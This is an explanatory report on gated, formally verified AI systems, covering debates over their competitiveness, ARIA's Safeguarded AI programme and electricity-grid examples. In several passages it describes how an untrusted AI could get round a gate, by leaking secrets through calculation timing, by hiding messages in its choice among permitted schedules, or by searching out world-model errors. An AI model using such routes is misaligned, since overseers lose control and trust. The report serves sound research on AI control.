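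The best candidates are small programs that many others depend on and whose purpose is easy to state. These include libraries that read files, compress data or encrypt messages, and the operating-system kernels they run on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines of code as the lower-risk investment. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* similarly argues, from the blockchain industry, that verification is uneconomical in most contexts but increasingly attractive for infrastructure, where one failure affects everything built on it. As proofs become cheaper, more programs should become good candidates. Cheaper proofs will help less with programs such as a social network's feed, where the hard part is agreeing on what the program should do.

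A verification gate is already practical for these candidates. A company could let an untrusted AI system rewrite a file-reading library and install the new version only if it comes with a proof that it never crashes and gives the same results as the old one. The gate wouldn't slow the library down, because the check happens once, before installation. It would stop mistakes and many kinds of sabotage. But a malicious model could still write code that meets the specification and leaks secrets through something the specification doesn't mention, such as how long each calculation takes. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* recommends that testers and reviewers concentrate on the parts that proofs leave out.

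There is strong evidence that verified software can be an early domain for guaranteed-safe AI, and fairly strong evidence that AI-written proofs can make it affordable. The evidence that people will adopt it is much weaker, because most of these projects are only months old and used programs chosen to suit the method. Maintainers now have to decide whether to install the verified versions and whether to update the proofs each time the code changes.

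## Arguments over whether gated systems can keep pace with frontier models

Outside software, people who work on verification disagree about whether gated systems can stay competitive as frontier models improve. Suppose unconstrained AI produces value V in a year. A gated system covers a share c of that value and keeps a fraction k of the quality on the tasks it covers, so it produces

c × k × V.

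Suppose a gated system can be used for work that makes up 30 percent of the value of unconstrained AI (c), and it keeps 90 percent of the value of that work (k). It then produces 27 percent of what unconstrained AI does. If better models double the value of unconstrained AI (V) and leave c and k unchanged, the gated system's output also doubles, so its share stays at 27 percent. That share falls only if c or k drops. Supporters expect k to hold up because the newest model can work behind the gate. Critics mostly doubt that c can be large, because they think nobody can specify or model most of what AI does.

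### Putting the newest model behind the gate

An owner can replace an older AI with the newest one and keep the same world model, specification and verifier, because the gate checks only what the AI proposes. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued this in the discussion under Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay critical of the approach. An untrusted AI in an untrusted data centre can supply both a solution and its proof, and the proof takes little compute to check. A more capable model should also find better solutions and find their proofs sooner.

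Engineers who verify the controller itself lose this advantage:

| What changes | Gate that checks outputs | Controller verified in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Same gate | New proof |
| The equipment or surroundings | New world model | New world model and new proof |
| The safety rules | New specification | New specification and new proof |

The new proof isn't feasible for frontier models anyway. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) pointed out that even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees, but replies that the guarantees concern the formal world model, not the AI's parameters.

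Even if engineers could verify a frontier model, the delay would leave it well behind newer models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If each proof took six months, a verified model would have a horizon of about 8.5 hours at release, when the newest model had 27. Six months later, just before the next verified model replaced it, its horizon would be about a tenth of the newest model's.

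A gate avoids that delay, but when the AI changes, the owner still has to measure how many of its proposals pass and may have to train it to make acceptable ones. The shield experiments showed that a gate can interfere far more with a reward-seeking AI than with a careful one, and a newer model may propose more profitable actions that the gate blocks more often.

The output of unconstrained AI also needs checking, and people do much of that work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If that output doubled, reading it would take the whole week, whereas a company can check twice as many proofs by buying more computers. A gate could therefore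 become cheaper relative to human review as AI produces more. But it would save reading time only on the properties it checks, and someone would still have to judge whether a report is useful or a contract is a good deal.

### Where machine learning is strongest

Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, and considers formal verification a valuable part of a wider set of safety methods. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds objects to proposals to use AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so this plan would be uncompetitive and would leave the risks of the remaining learned systems unsolved.

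Programmers use a learned network for face recognition, for example, because nobody can write rules that identify a face equally well. The network can still make proposals in a gated system, so Omohundro sees no need to give up machine learning. But if nobody can write rules for the task, people may also be unable to specify an acceptable result. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism would then apply to the range of tasks a gated system can handle, even where the gate doesn't reduce quality.

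Ammann concedes much of this. She considers chatbots a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large group. The approach suits domains that scientists understand well and where small errors don't quickly grow into large ones, such as supply chain management. Ammann hopes to cover a wide range of uses by building many narrow systems with the same tools.

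Hatfield-Dodds replied that supporters cite such closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's best answer is that narrow systems could secure software and infrastructure against attacks by other AI. For that purpose, gated systems only have to be good enough for the owners of that infrastructure to install them, even if they can't match chatbots at conversation.

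Developments since the 2024 talk have weakened the idea that machine learning is strongest where nobody can specify success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an account of METR's results in which models do better at coding than at tasks that need judgment. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. Many of the areas where AI has improved fastest are therefore also those where a gate is easiest to build. The overlap is only partial, because a developer can train a model on a hundred test cases, but a gate needs a property that holds for every input.

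### Turning a tool into an agent

Some researchers would restrict AI to tools that answer questions and don't act. Hatfield-Dodds considers this restriction unstable. A user can ask the tool for a robot's next action as a list of commands. A few lines of code can then send the commands to the robot, return the results to the tool and request the next action. This loop turns the tool into an agent, and anyone who benefits from automation has a reason to write it.

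The loop doesn't bypass a gate on the robot, because the gate still checks every command. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro answers that infrastructure should refuse any request from an AI that comes without a proof that it obeys the rules. This moves the restriction from the AI to the equipment, so the restriction works even if users turn every tool into an agent.

Omohundro notes that a capable small model can already run on a $90 computer, so governments can't control AI just by regulating a few large data centres. Every machine that could do serious harm would need its own gate, which greatly increases the number of gates required. An owner who leaves out the gate avoids the cost of building it and can run the same AI without restrictions, so Hatfield-Dodds's point about competition still applies wherever no rule requires a gate.

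### Missing models of the physical world

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the serious dangers of AI are physical and social. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the software followed its design, but this did not guarantee that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By those figures, eliminating every software failure would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

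A second problem is collecting enough data. Even a perfect model of a person would need a description of that person's current state, and Google researchers needed several years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of one human brain. Dickson concludes that people can at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and no guarantees against most of the AI threats that worry them, including harmful synthetic DNA.

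Omohundro replies with the example of bridges. Engineers design bridges without simulating every atom. They use equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and they know the conditions under which these hold. The world has about five million bridges, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers could write the same rules in Lean, and an AI system could then prove that its design follows them.

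Ammann replies that a useful model doesn't have to be complete. Like the server-room model, it can give a ceiling instead of a forecast, in which case it needs only limits on the starting conditions. Her example of a good simplification is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulated arena. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, including all those against beginners. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the error of that approximation. The robot therefore shows that a simple model can be good enough for competent play, which is a lower standard than a guarantee.

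The two sides disagree less than it seems about guarantees that cover only short periods. Ammann considers these guarantees valuable because an operator can renew them or hand control to a backup. This approach works for a cooling system that can return to full power within minutes, but not for an action whose harm appears years later.

Rare equipment failures are a harder case for both replies. Omohundro cited the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, and asked how much designs that guarantee protection against such flaws would be worth. Another participant thought this case particularly hard to improve with proofs, because power sources never fail on a circuit diagram, a model of the ship's basic physics would be impossibly large, and no level of detail in between is obviously right. Omohundro answered that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but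 can limit their probability and the damage they cause. For example, designers could require that the backup generator also powers the propeller. Such a limit still depends on reliable failure rates for each part, and on someone having anticipated the failure. Dickson's argument is therefore much stronger for new or poorly understood systems than for equipment whose failures engineers have recorded for decades.

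### Better models can find more errors in a gate

Another weakness of Omohundro's bridge example is that design rules work partly because engineers want the bridge to stand. A critic commenting on Dickson's essay pointed out that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every current rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every action available to a defined class of attackers.

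This problem can arise even if the AI isn't malicious. Suppose one in 10,000 plans that pass the gate causes harm that the world model wrongly rules out, and these plans look the most profitable because the model leaves out the cost of that harm. An AI that compares 100 plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding and choosing one of them. An AI that compares 20,000 plans has about an 86 percent chance. Changing only the AI can therefore make the system far more dangerous, even though every proof is still valid.

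Replacing the AI with a stronger one without new verification is therefore safe only if the world model is a sound over-approximation for every possible action. It isn't enough for the model to have matched the results of the old AI's actions. The owner can compensate with a more cautious world model, but the gate will then refuse more good actions, and k will fall.

A very capable AI might also use permitted actions to send hidden messages. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Engineers would have to define the best schedule exactly, including how to break ties, and the AI would have to prove that no other schedule qualifies. Ammann also allows a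 looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry. Either version makes the specification harder to write and the proof harder to produce, and the owner needs this extra work only because the AI is so capable.

### An upper bound on coverage

A commenter who has worked on program synthesis asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work people could formally specify. Data on current AI use allow a rough upper bound on that fraction for the work people already give to chatbots.

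According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, in February 2026. If gates could cover all of these tasks and nothing else, they would cover 35 percent of conversations. Real coverage would be lower because many computing tasks, such as explaining an error message or choosing the look of a web page, have no formal specification.

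This total also includes conversations that aren't for work. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* gives figures from the same report: 42 percent of conversations are for personal use and 12 percent are for coursework, which leaves about 46 percent for work. If every computing conversation were for work, computing would make up 35/46, or 76 percent, of work conversations. That is the safer upper bound for the commenter's question, but it is very loose because students and hobbyists write programs too.

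Neither figure measures monetary value. If computing conversations were worth twice as much on average as the others, computing would account for 52 percent of total value instead of 35. The assumption that gates cover only computing is also too strict, because Ciliberto's group has described a gate for travel bookings.

Use also varies between services. PPC Land reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, the computing share fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai but rose by 14 percent in the interface developers use, so the bound for developers may be higher. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT. These mostly involve the open natural language that Ammann considers unsuitable, so the bound for ChatGPT is probably lower. A better estimate would separate working programs from explanations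 and advice. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a classifier that labels each conversation's output, which could help.

In Dalrymple's game, a successful programme lets safe AI earn 16.9 percent of unconstrained AI's profit during the restriction. To reach that figure from chatbot work alone, people would have to specify 48 percent of the computing tasks, assuming that all conversations are equally valuable and that the gate causes no other losses. This makes 16.9 percent look ambitious for the current chatbot market. But the usage data leave out work that chatbots don't do, such as running physical equipment, where gated systems could earn money without taking any from chatbots.

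### Building a world model while AI improves

A gate can use the newest AI only once someone has built the world model and specification for its domain. Until then, unconstrained AI has no gated competitor there. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, frontier models would improve as follows while engineers build the gate:

| Time to build the gate | Growth in frontier time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
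| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 4 years | 10,000 times |

Software projects have spanned this whole range. Anthropic and Theorem took a few weeks to produce the proofs for 123 libraries, while Amazon's verified authorization engine took four years. The last row assumes that the trend continues for four years, and nobody can know whether it will.

Frontier models also change several times during a long project. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours (uncertainty range 5 to 66), up from about five for Opus 4.5. At that release rate, about five new models would come out during a one-year project, so engineers should avoid designing a gate around the behavior of any one model.

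The growth in the table doesn't measure lost value, because a cooling controller doesn't need to complete 27-hour programming tasks. The owner goes without the benefits of automation while engineers build the gate, but once it is ready, the controller can use the latest AI immediately, so the delay doesn't have to leave it permanently behind. However, if the surroundings change so often that engineers must keep rebuilding the world model, the owner faces the delay each time.

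The doubling time is fairly certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Within that margin, time horizons grow by a factor of 8 to 13 in a year. The lengths of the horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

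AI may also be improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, builders of gates have more time than the table suggests. But progress could also accelerate, leaving them less time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

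The same progress could shorten construction. Ammann expects AI assistants to propose parts of a world model and find counterexamples to a specification, while people check the result. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but much less with modelling and specification, and thought that major help against serious AI threats would arrive only with superintelligence, if at all. AI has already exceeded that forecast for software, where agents now copy parts of Python into formal models as well as writing proofs. Dickson's distinction between proof and modelling still matters for physical systems. If modelling takes 12 months and proof 24, and AI makes modelling twice as fast and proof a hundred times as fast, the total falls from 36 months to about 6.2, of which 6 are modelling.

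Some of that time is spent waiting for the right conditions to collect data. A world model of a server room has to cover hot weather, and if nobody has kept records, the engineers may have to wait until summer to take measurements. Owners who already have tested models and years of operating data can skip most of this wait, so they have a much better chance of building a gate before frontier models advance far.

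## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme as a case report

Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that ARIA built on Dalrymple's founding thesis, is the largest practical test of gated AI so far. It began in mid-2024 and aimed to use gated AI in industries such as power and logistics. By late 2026, ARIA had moved its new demonstrations to computer security instead. Its reasons are relevant to which domain is likely to adopt gated AI first, although ARIA is only one funder and cancelled the most relevant experiments before anyone ran them.

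### Three doubts and three demonstrations

Dalrymple organised the programme around three common doubts about guaranteed-safe AI. Each doubt had its own technical area and a demonstration meant to refute it.

| Doubt | Technical area | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Scaffolding | A tool that lets experts without mathematical training write models and specifications of systems such as power grids and epidemics |
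| Even with a specification, "it wouldn't be economically competitive" to train AI that provably meets it | Machine learning | A learned controller, tested in simulation, that has proven limits on risk and outperforms uncertified controllers |
| Even if such AI existed, "no one would really use" it | Applications | An organisation that keeps a gated system running in production |

Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a working example in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The example had to improve on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations, which are easier to beat than an unconstrained frontier model. The test was harder in the machine-learning area, where a certified controller had to beat uncertified ones.

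The thesis gives an example of what a safety specification could look like. In words, it requires that

P(someone comes to harm when the AI acts, and would not have if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

To check this, a verifier has to compare what happens in the same scenario when the AI acts and when it does nothing. Suppose an AI system controls a patient's medication, and the world model contains 100,000 equally likely scenarios. The patient comes to harm in 60 of them if the AI does nothing and in 50 if it acts, with 35 scenarios in both groups. The AI therefore prevents harm in 25 scenarios and causes it in 15. Since 15 in 100,000 is above the limit, the specification rules this system out, even though the system makes harm less likely overall.

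Doctors would disagree about that result. People can write a precise definition of safety, but they also have to agree on it and define "harm" for the case at hand. Dalrymple included research on how the people affected could decide such questions together.

ARIA spread its early funding across many teams. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but it lists 22 theory projects. Together, these projects are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Innovate UK Business Connect, which publicises research funding, lists another £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interfaces. As of April 2025, nine teams across the UK were to work on the applications area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding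 to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

### Seven criteria for an early domain

The thesis lists seven features that would make an application area suitable for an early demonstration. The examples here are only illustrations.

- The problem should come in many sizes, from trivial to larger than anyone can handle today, so that researchers can measure progress. A delivery van with three stops has 6 possible routes, and one with ten stops has 3.6 million.
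- Scientists should already understand the problem and be able to take the necessary measurements. Engineers know how water moves through pipes, so the difficulty in a city's water network is the number of pipes and pumps. Treatment for depression would be a poor first choice because researchers still disagree about the causes.
- Small errors must not grow until they swamp the prediction. If a temperature error of 0.1 degrees doubles every two days, it reaches 3.2 degrees after ten days, and after twenty the forecast is worthless.
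- Unreliability should be what currently keeps automation out. A hospital might reject an AI-controlled insulin pump for that reason, and a guarantee could change its mind. Viewers already accept film recommendations without one.
- The data should be free of systematic bias, or the team should have a plan to deal with it. Pressure readings from a pipe are unlikely to cause trouble. Arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol, so an AI system that learns from them may send more patrols to the same streets.
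- Automated control should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. At the 5.33 percent discount rate in Dalrymple's game, £200 million a year forever is worth about £3.8 billion today, which fits the programme's target of billions.
- People should already have some way of handling the problem, so that researchers have a baseline. If a wholesaler's current method leaves 3 percent of orders unfilled, a gated system should leave fewer unfilled at the same cost.

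Known science and predictability make a sound world model possible. The need for trust affects competition because, in domains that require it, the alternative to gated AI is often no AI at all.

Dalrymple didn't apply the criteria strictly to his own candidates. Besides energy, telecommunications, supply chains, medical devices, clinical trials and flight control, he listed weather prediction, although the weather becomes unpredictable after a while, and research planning, although nobody has a well-tested theory of how discoveries happen.

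None of the seven criteria measures how quickly a team can try something, see it fail and try again. A domain can meet all seven and still take years to produce a result. By late 2025, ARIA was much more concerned about time.

### The £18 million award that ARIA dropped

ARIA had planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning area. The organisation's researchers would have adapted frontier models to write world models and search for proofs, and trained controllers that are easy to verify. They would have worked under tight security, because Dalrymple expected success to make AI easier to misuse as well. In a slightly later edition of the thesis, he widened this area to include some methods whose risk estimates are guaranteed to become correct only as computing power grows without limit. This guarantee is weaker than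 a proven bound, because the estimate can be wrong when an operator has to act on it.

According to ARIA's funding page, ARIA funded up to five teams to work on full proposals for three and a half months. It set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for the main award, but never made the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He had come to think he would probably select none of the applicants, because he now expected many of the capabilities they would develop to "come online soon by default". When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and the chief executive agreed.

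His forecast has held up well for software proofs. Less than a year later, Anthropic, working outside the programme, announced Claude's proofs for 123 libraries. But the award was also supposed to pay for the direct comparison between certified and uncertified controllers, and ARIA moved the £18 million to its tools instead. Better general models make a certified controller easier to build, but someone still has to build it and run the comparison.

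### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

In 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its cyber-physical applications, which was meant to lead to a gated system in real use. The first-phase teams had been studying users' needs and drafting models and specifications by hand. ARIA let them finish, and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

On its programme page, ARIA attributes the decision to the speed of AI progress. It had thought that developers might not openly release "high-risk dual-use AI" (AI that can do both good and harm), but concluded that this was wrong. The original plan was to demonstrate a way of deploying powerful AI that was much safer than a general chat interface. Suppose an AI model can plan an attack on a water company. If its developer allows it to be used only for approved tasks, that restriction protects the company even if the company's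 own software is weak. Once anyone can use an equally capable model without the restriction, the company has to rely on its own defences. Steve Omohundro's proposal to restrict the equipment instead of the AI follows the same logic.

Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 adds that "timely international consensus" on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple's game depends on each player trusting that the other will also choose safe design. The goal of making software harder to attack depends much less on trust between rivals, because a water company, for example, can do this whether or not AI developers agree.

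The new thesis has two technical areas, tools and applications. The tools are for many AI agents working on proofs at the same time. One planned component is a database that can refuse a new entry unless it comes with a valid proof. Each agent would work on its own copy and share its results later, so agents don't have to wait for one another. Other researchers are designing ways for a small human team to examine the specifications and assumptions, because people still have to trust these.

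Dalrymple said he turned to information technology first because AI was changing society sooner than he had expected, so the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and because feedback is much faster in this field. He also wanted tools that help people oversee AI systems as those systems take on longer research tasks. His leading idea for a first product was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of the connections in these systems now run over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

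ARIA's call for proposals also argues that engineers can in principle prove a program safe from "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of data sent to a computer. Unlike physical surroundings, a program's possible inputs can be described completely, because they are all sequences of bits. A proof that none of these inputs causes forbidden behaviour would offset the attacker's usual advantage of needing only one way in while defenders have to secure every entry point.

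The call estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide, or £1.5 to £2 trillion of a £5 trillion annual total. The total is a rough estimate from 2020, but the split matters more, because it implies that even perfect proofs for all software would leave at least 60 percent of the damage. That remainder comes from causes such as deceived employees, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers.

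ARIA could also cite the precedent of HACMS, the DARPA programme in which attackers failed to break into verified vehicles. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

Software meets most of the seven criteria. Problems range from a single function to a whole operating system, and existing programs provide a baseline. The science is mostly known, although according to the call, processor manuals often describe behaviour in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. Software fits the need for trust least well, because companies already install unverified AI-written code, so a verified program has to compete with unverified AI from the start. ARIA gained speed by choosing software, but gated AI faces stronger competition there than it would in a plant that allows no AI.

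### Eight projects and a red team

The call of 20 May 2026 offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, and one red team to attack it. ARIA later announced £22 million for eight projects, an average of £2.75 million each. The call is still open, and Innovate UK Business Connect lists £2.5 to £3.5 million for each further blue team. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA compares the scale of effort that critical systems might need to the worldwide work on the year-2000 date problem.

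The projects will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware that people actually use. In its announcement, ARIA gives code on millions of Android devices and the boundary that contains AI agents as examples of what the projects will protect. Moon and Varshney verified this kind of boundary for the small framework PocketFlow.

The call itself has more detailed examples, which are suggestions to applicants and not a list of the funded projects. One is a verified SSH server, the program through which administrators log in to most servers from a distance. Another is the control software for a private network based on WireGuard, a widely used encryption protocol. This software determines which devices can find and contact each other, and its proof would have two parts:

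- When the network starts, each device can find and reach only what the access policy permits.
- If that is true before a device joins, changes its keys or loses its access, it is also true afterwards.

By induction, the rule then holds at all times. For example, if an administrator revokes a stolen laptop's access, the thief can't use the laptop's old settings to reach the rest of the network.

This proof would assume that the service that issues identities is correct. If the service gives a valid identity to an impostor, the impostor gets in even though the theorem is still true. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, considers such gaps unavoidable because specifications never capture exactly what people want, and modern programs belong to larger systems whose owners don't share their code with each other. Saxe concludes that nobody can verify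 these systems perfectly without "dangerous simplifications". That is a good reason to distrust claims about whole systems, but a proof about one component can still remove many ways to attack it.

ARIA hired attackers to look for what the proofs leave out. The call divides the work into eight-week sprints:

1. For six weeks, a blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification against a stated class of attackers. The red team can watch all of this work.
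2. For one week, the red team tries to break in. It reports every attempt and supplies whatever others need to reproduce a successful attack.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

No organisation can serve on both sides. ARIA expects the targets to become more ambitious as AI improves. The timetable runs from September 2026 to November 2027 and has room for at most eight sprints.

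The schedule works only if AI does most of the proving. A typical blue team has two to four people, so even a team of four has only 24 person-weeks for each build. Proving the functional correctness of seL4 took 11 person-years, more than 20 times as much work. ARIA expects teams to spend an average of up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. Over eight sprints, that could total £1.6 million, more than half of an average project's budget.

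The red team has one week to attack, whereas the HACMS red team had six weeks for each assessment. A sprint in which nobody breaks in is therefore weaker evidence of security than a similar result from HACMS, even though the attackers can prepare during the build and use AI themselves. The call expected the red team to deal with three to five blue teams at once, so if most of the eight projects are blue teams, the red team will have less time for each than planned.

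The call treats adoption as the "ultimate test of success". ARIA will judge teams partly on whether operators can realistically install and maintain what the teams build, and it requires teams to publish all specifications and proofs. If a team takes no steps towards deployment within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the software for others to use.

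### How much the pivot counts against physical systems

ARIA said it cancelled the second phase because of the pace of AI, and did not report that gated control of physical systems had failed. Ammann's thesis still lists energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices as later targets, and mentions a possible further call for applications in 2027. The cancellation is therefore only weak evidence that these domains are unsuitable.

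A rough calculation shows how weak. Suppose someone thought it 50 percent likely that a gated cyber-physical system could be in production by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes. Suppose also that ARIA would have cancelled the second phase with 60 percent probability if this was feasible, and 90 percent if it was not. After the cancellation, the estimate should fall to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40 percent.

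The inputs are invented, but any reasonable values would give a modest change, because rapid AI progress gave ARIA a reason to cancel in both cases.

The pivot is better evidence about the order in which domains will adopt gated AI. The programme had about 19 months left when the new thesis came out. In that time, engineers who need hot-weather data may get only one or two summers, while a software team can build a system, have it attacked and start again within eight weeks. Anyone who needs results by a fixed date has the same reason to begin with software. ARIA's choice is weak evidence about whether an electricity company should start building a world model now, because such a company plans decades ahead.

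The doubt about competitiveness is the least tested of Dalrymple's three doubts. The cybersecurity projects may show whether verified software is fast and practical, but they won't show whether a certified learned controller can beat uncertified ones, and the programme no longer has an experiment dedicated to that question.

The projects will test the doubt about specifying software. For physical systems, the nine early application teams and the theorists can supply specifications, but people will learn much more about what those specifications miss once a gate is running.

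Of these doubts, the programme could most visibly refute the one about use, if operators install the verified components by the end of 2027. That would still be a narrower result than Dalrymple wanted, because AI does its work on a verified firewall before installation, and an operator who accepts the firewall hasn't agreed to let AI run the pumps. The work on containing AI agents is closer to the original aim, because an untrusted AI system keeps acting after installation, behind a boundary that people have verified.

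## Electricity grids in simulation and feasibility studies

Electricity grids are still among ARIA's later targets, although ARIA cancelled the phase that might have put a gated system into service on a grid. Researchers have tested several of the parts such a system would need, mostly in simulation. Their results include figures for cost, speed and remaining violations, and help show which grid jobs gated AI could take over first.

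### What a grid operator has to get right

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation must match demand from second to second. Each line can carry only so much power before it overheats, and the voltage must stay in a narrow band, often within 5 percent of its nominal value. Operators look for the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within these limits, a calculation called *optimal power flow*. Under the *N-1 rule*, the grid must also keep working after losing any one of its N components, such as a line or a generator.

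When a line fails, its power moves to the other lines. In a simplified model, the new flow on line A after line B fails is

f_A + d × f_B,

where f_A and f_B are the flows before the failure and d is a fixed fraction that depends on the grid's layout. If A carries 60 MW, B carries 50 MW and d is 0.4, A will carry 80 MW after the failure. With a limit of 75 MW, the grid breaks the N-1 rule even though A isn't overloaded yet.

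This simplified version is the *DC model*, which treats voltages as constant and ignores losses in the wires. The *AC model* includes both, but its equations are nonlinear and the cheapest solution is hard to find. Engineers trust these equations for lines and transformers. Other parts of the grid are much harder to model:

- Customers can change their demand without warning. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, has seen large customers cut their demand or swing it up and down within seconds, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026). Operators then have little or no time to respond.
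- Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect through *inverters*, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on their control software. Britain's system operator, NESO, says its current systems aren't equipped for a grid dominated by such equipment, as Current±'s *NESO uses neural networks for grid stability* reports. Detailed simulations can capture the fast changes in power but run slowly, so NESO is developing neural networks to imitate them. A gate that relied on such a network would also need a proven limit on its error.
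- Owners of batteries and generators respond to prices, and their responses change the prices.
- Attackers can falsify measurements or switch many devices at the same moment, which past data may not show.

A world model can cover a range of possible behaviour for each of these, but a wider range makes the gate more costly to run.

### The price of a safety margin

Suppose a town needs 150 MW. Cheap power at £30 per MWh comes over a line with a limit of 100 MW, and local generators supply the rest at £80. With the line full, an hour's electricity costs

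100 × £30 + 50 × £80 = £7,000.

Now suppose an AI system chooses the generator settings and a gate checks them. If the world model can be wrong about the flow by 5 MW, the gate has to keep the predicted flow at or below 95 MW. The cost rises to

95 × £30 + 55 × £80 = £7,250,

or 3.6 percent more. With an error of at most 1 MW, the cost is £7,050, only 0.7 percent more. The AI and the safety rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from uncertainty in the world model. If the line is full all year, reducing the error from 5 MW to 1 MW saves about £1.75 million. If it is full a tenth of the time, the saving is £175,000, which might still pay for better sensors.

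Grid operators already pay for caution without any AI. Suppose the town has a second, identical line. Together the two lines could carry all 150 MW, at a cost of £4,500 an hour, but if one failed, the other would have to carry 50 percent more than its limit. To rule that out, an operator following the N-1 rule imports only 100 MW, which raises the cost to £7,000 an hour. The rule therefore costs £2,500 an hour, ten times as much as the gate's 5 MW margin.

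Some of that money could go to gated AI. An overloaded line usually takes minutes to overheat. If a controller could provably start 50 MW of local generation in that time, the operator could safely use both lines and save up to £2,500 an hour. An unverified controller might work just as well, but the operator would have no good reason to give up the precaution without the guarantee, so the saving would depend on it.

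### Checking a plan against thousands of failures

In the DC model, checking a proposed set of generator outputs, or *dispatch*, is easy even for a large grid. The largest test case in *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) has 8,316 *buses* (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), 11,972 lines and 6,289 possible failures. A gate would have to apply the formula for line failures about 75 million times, which should take an ordinary computer about a second. Finding the best dispatch is much harder. With every failure included, the commercial solver Gurobi ran into memory limits on grids with more than 617 buses.

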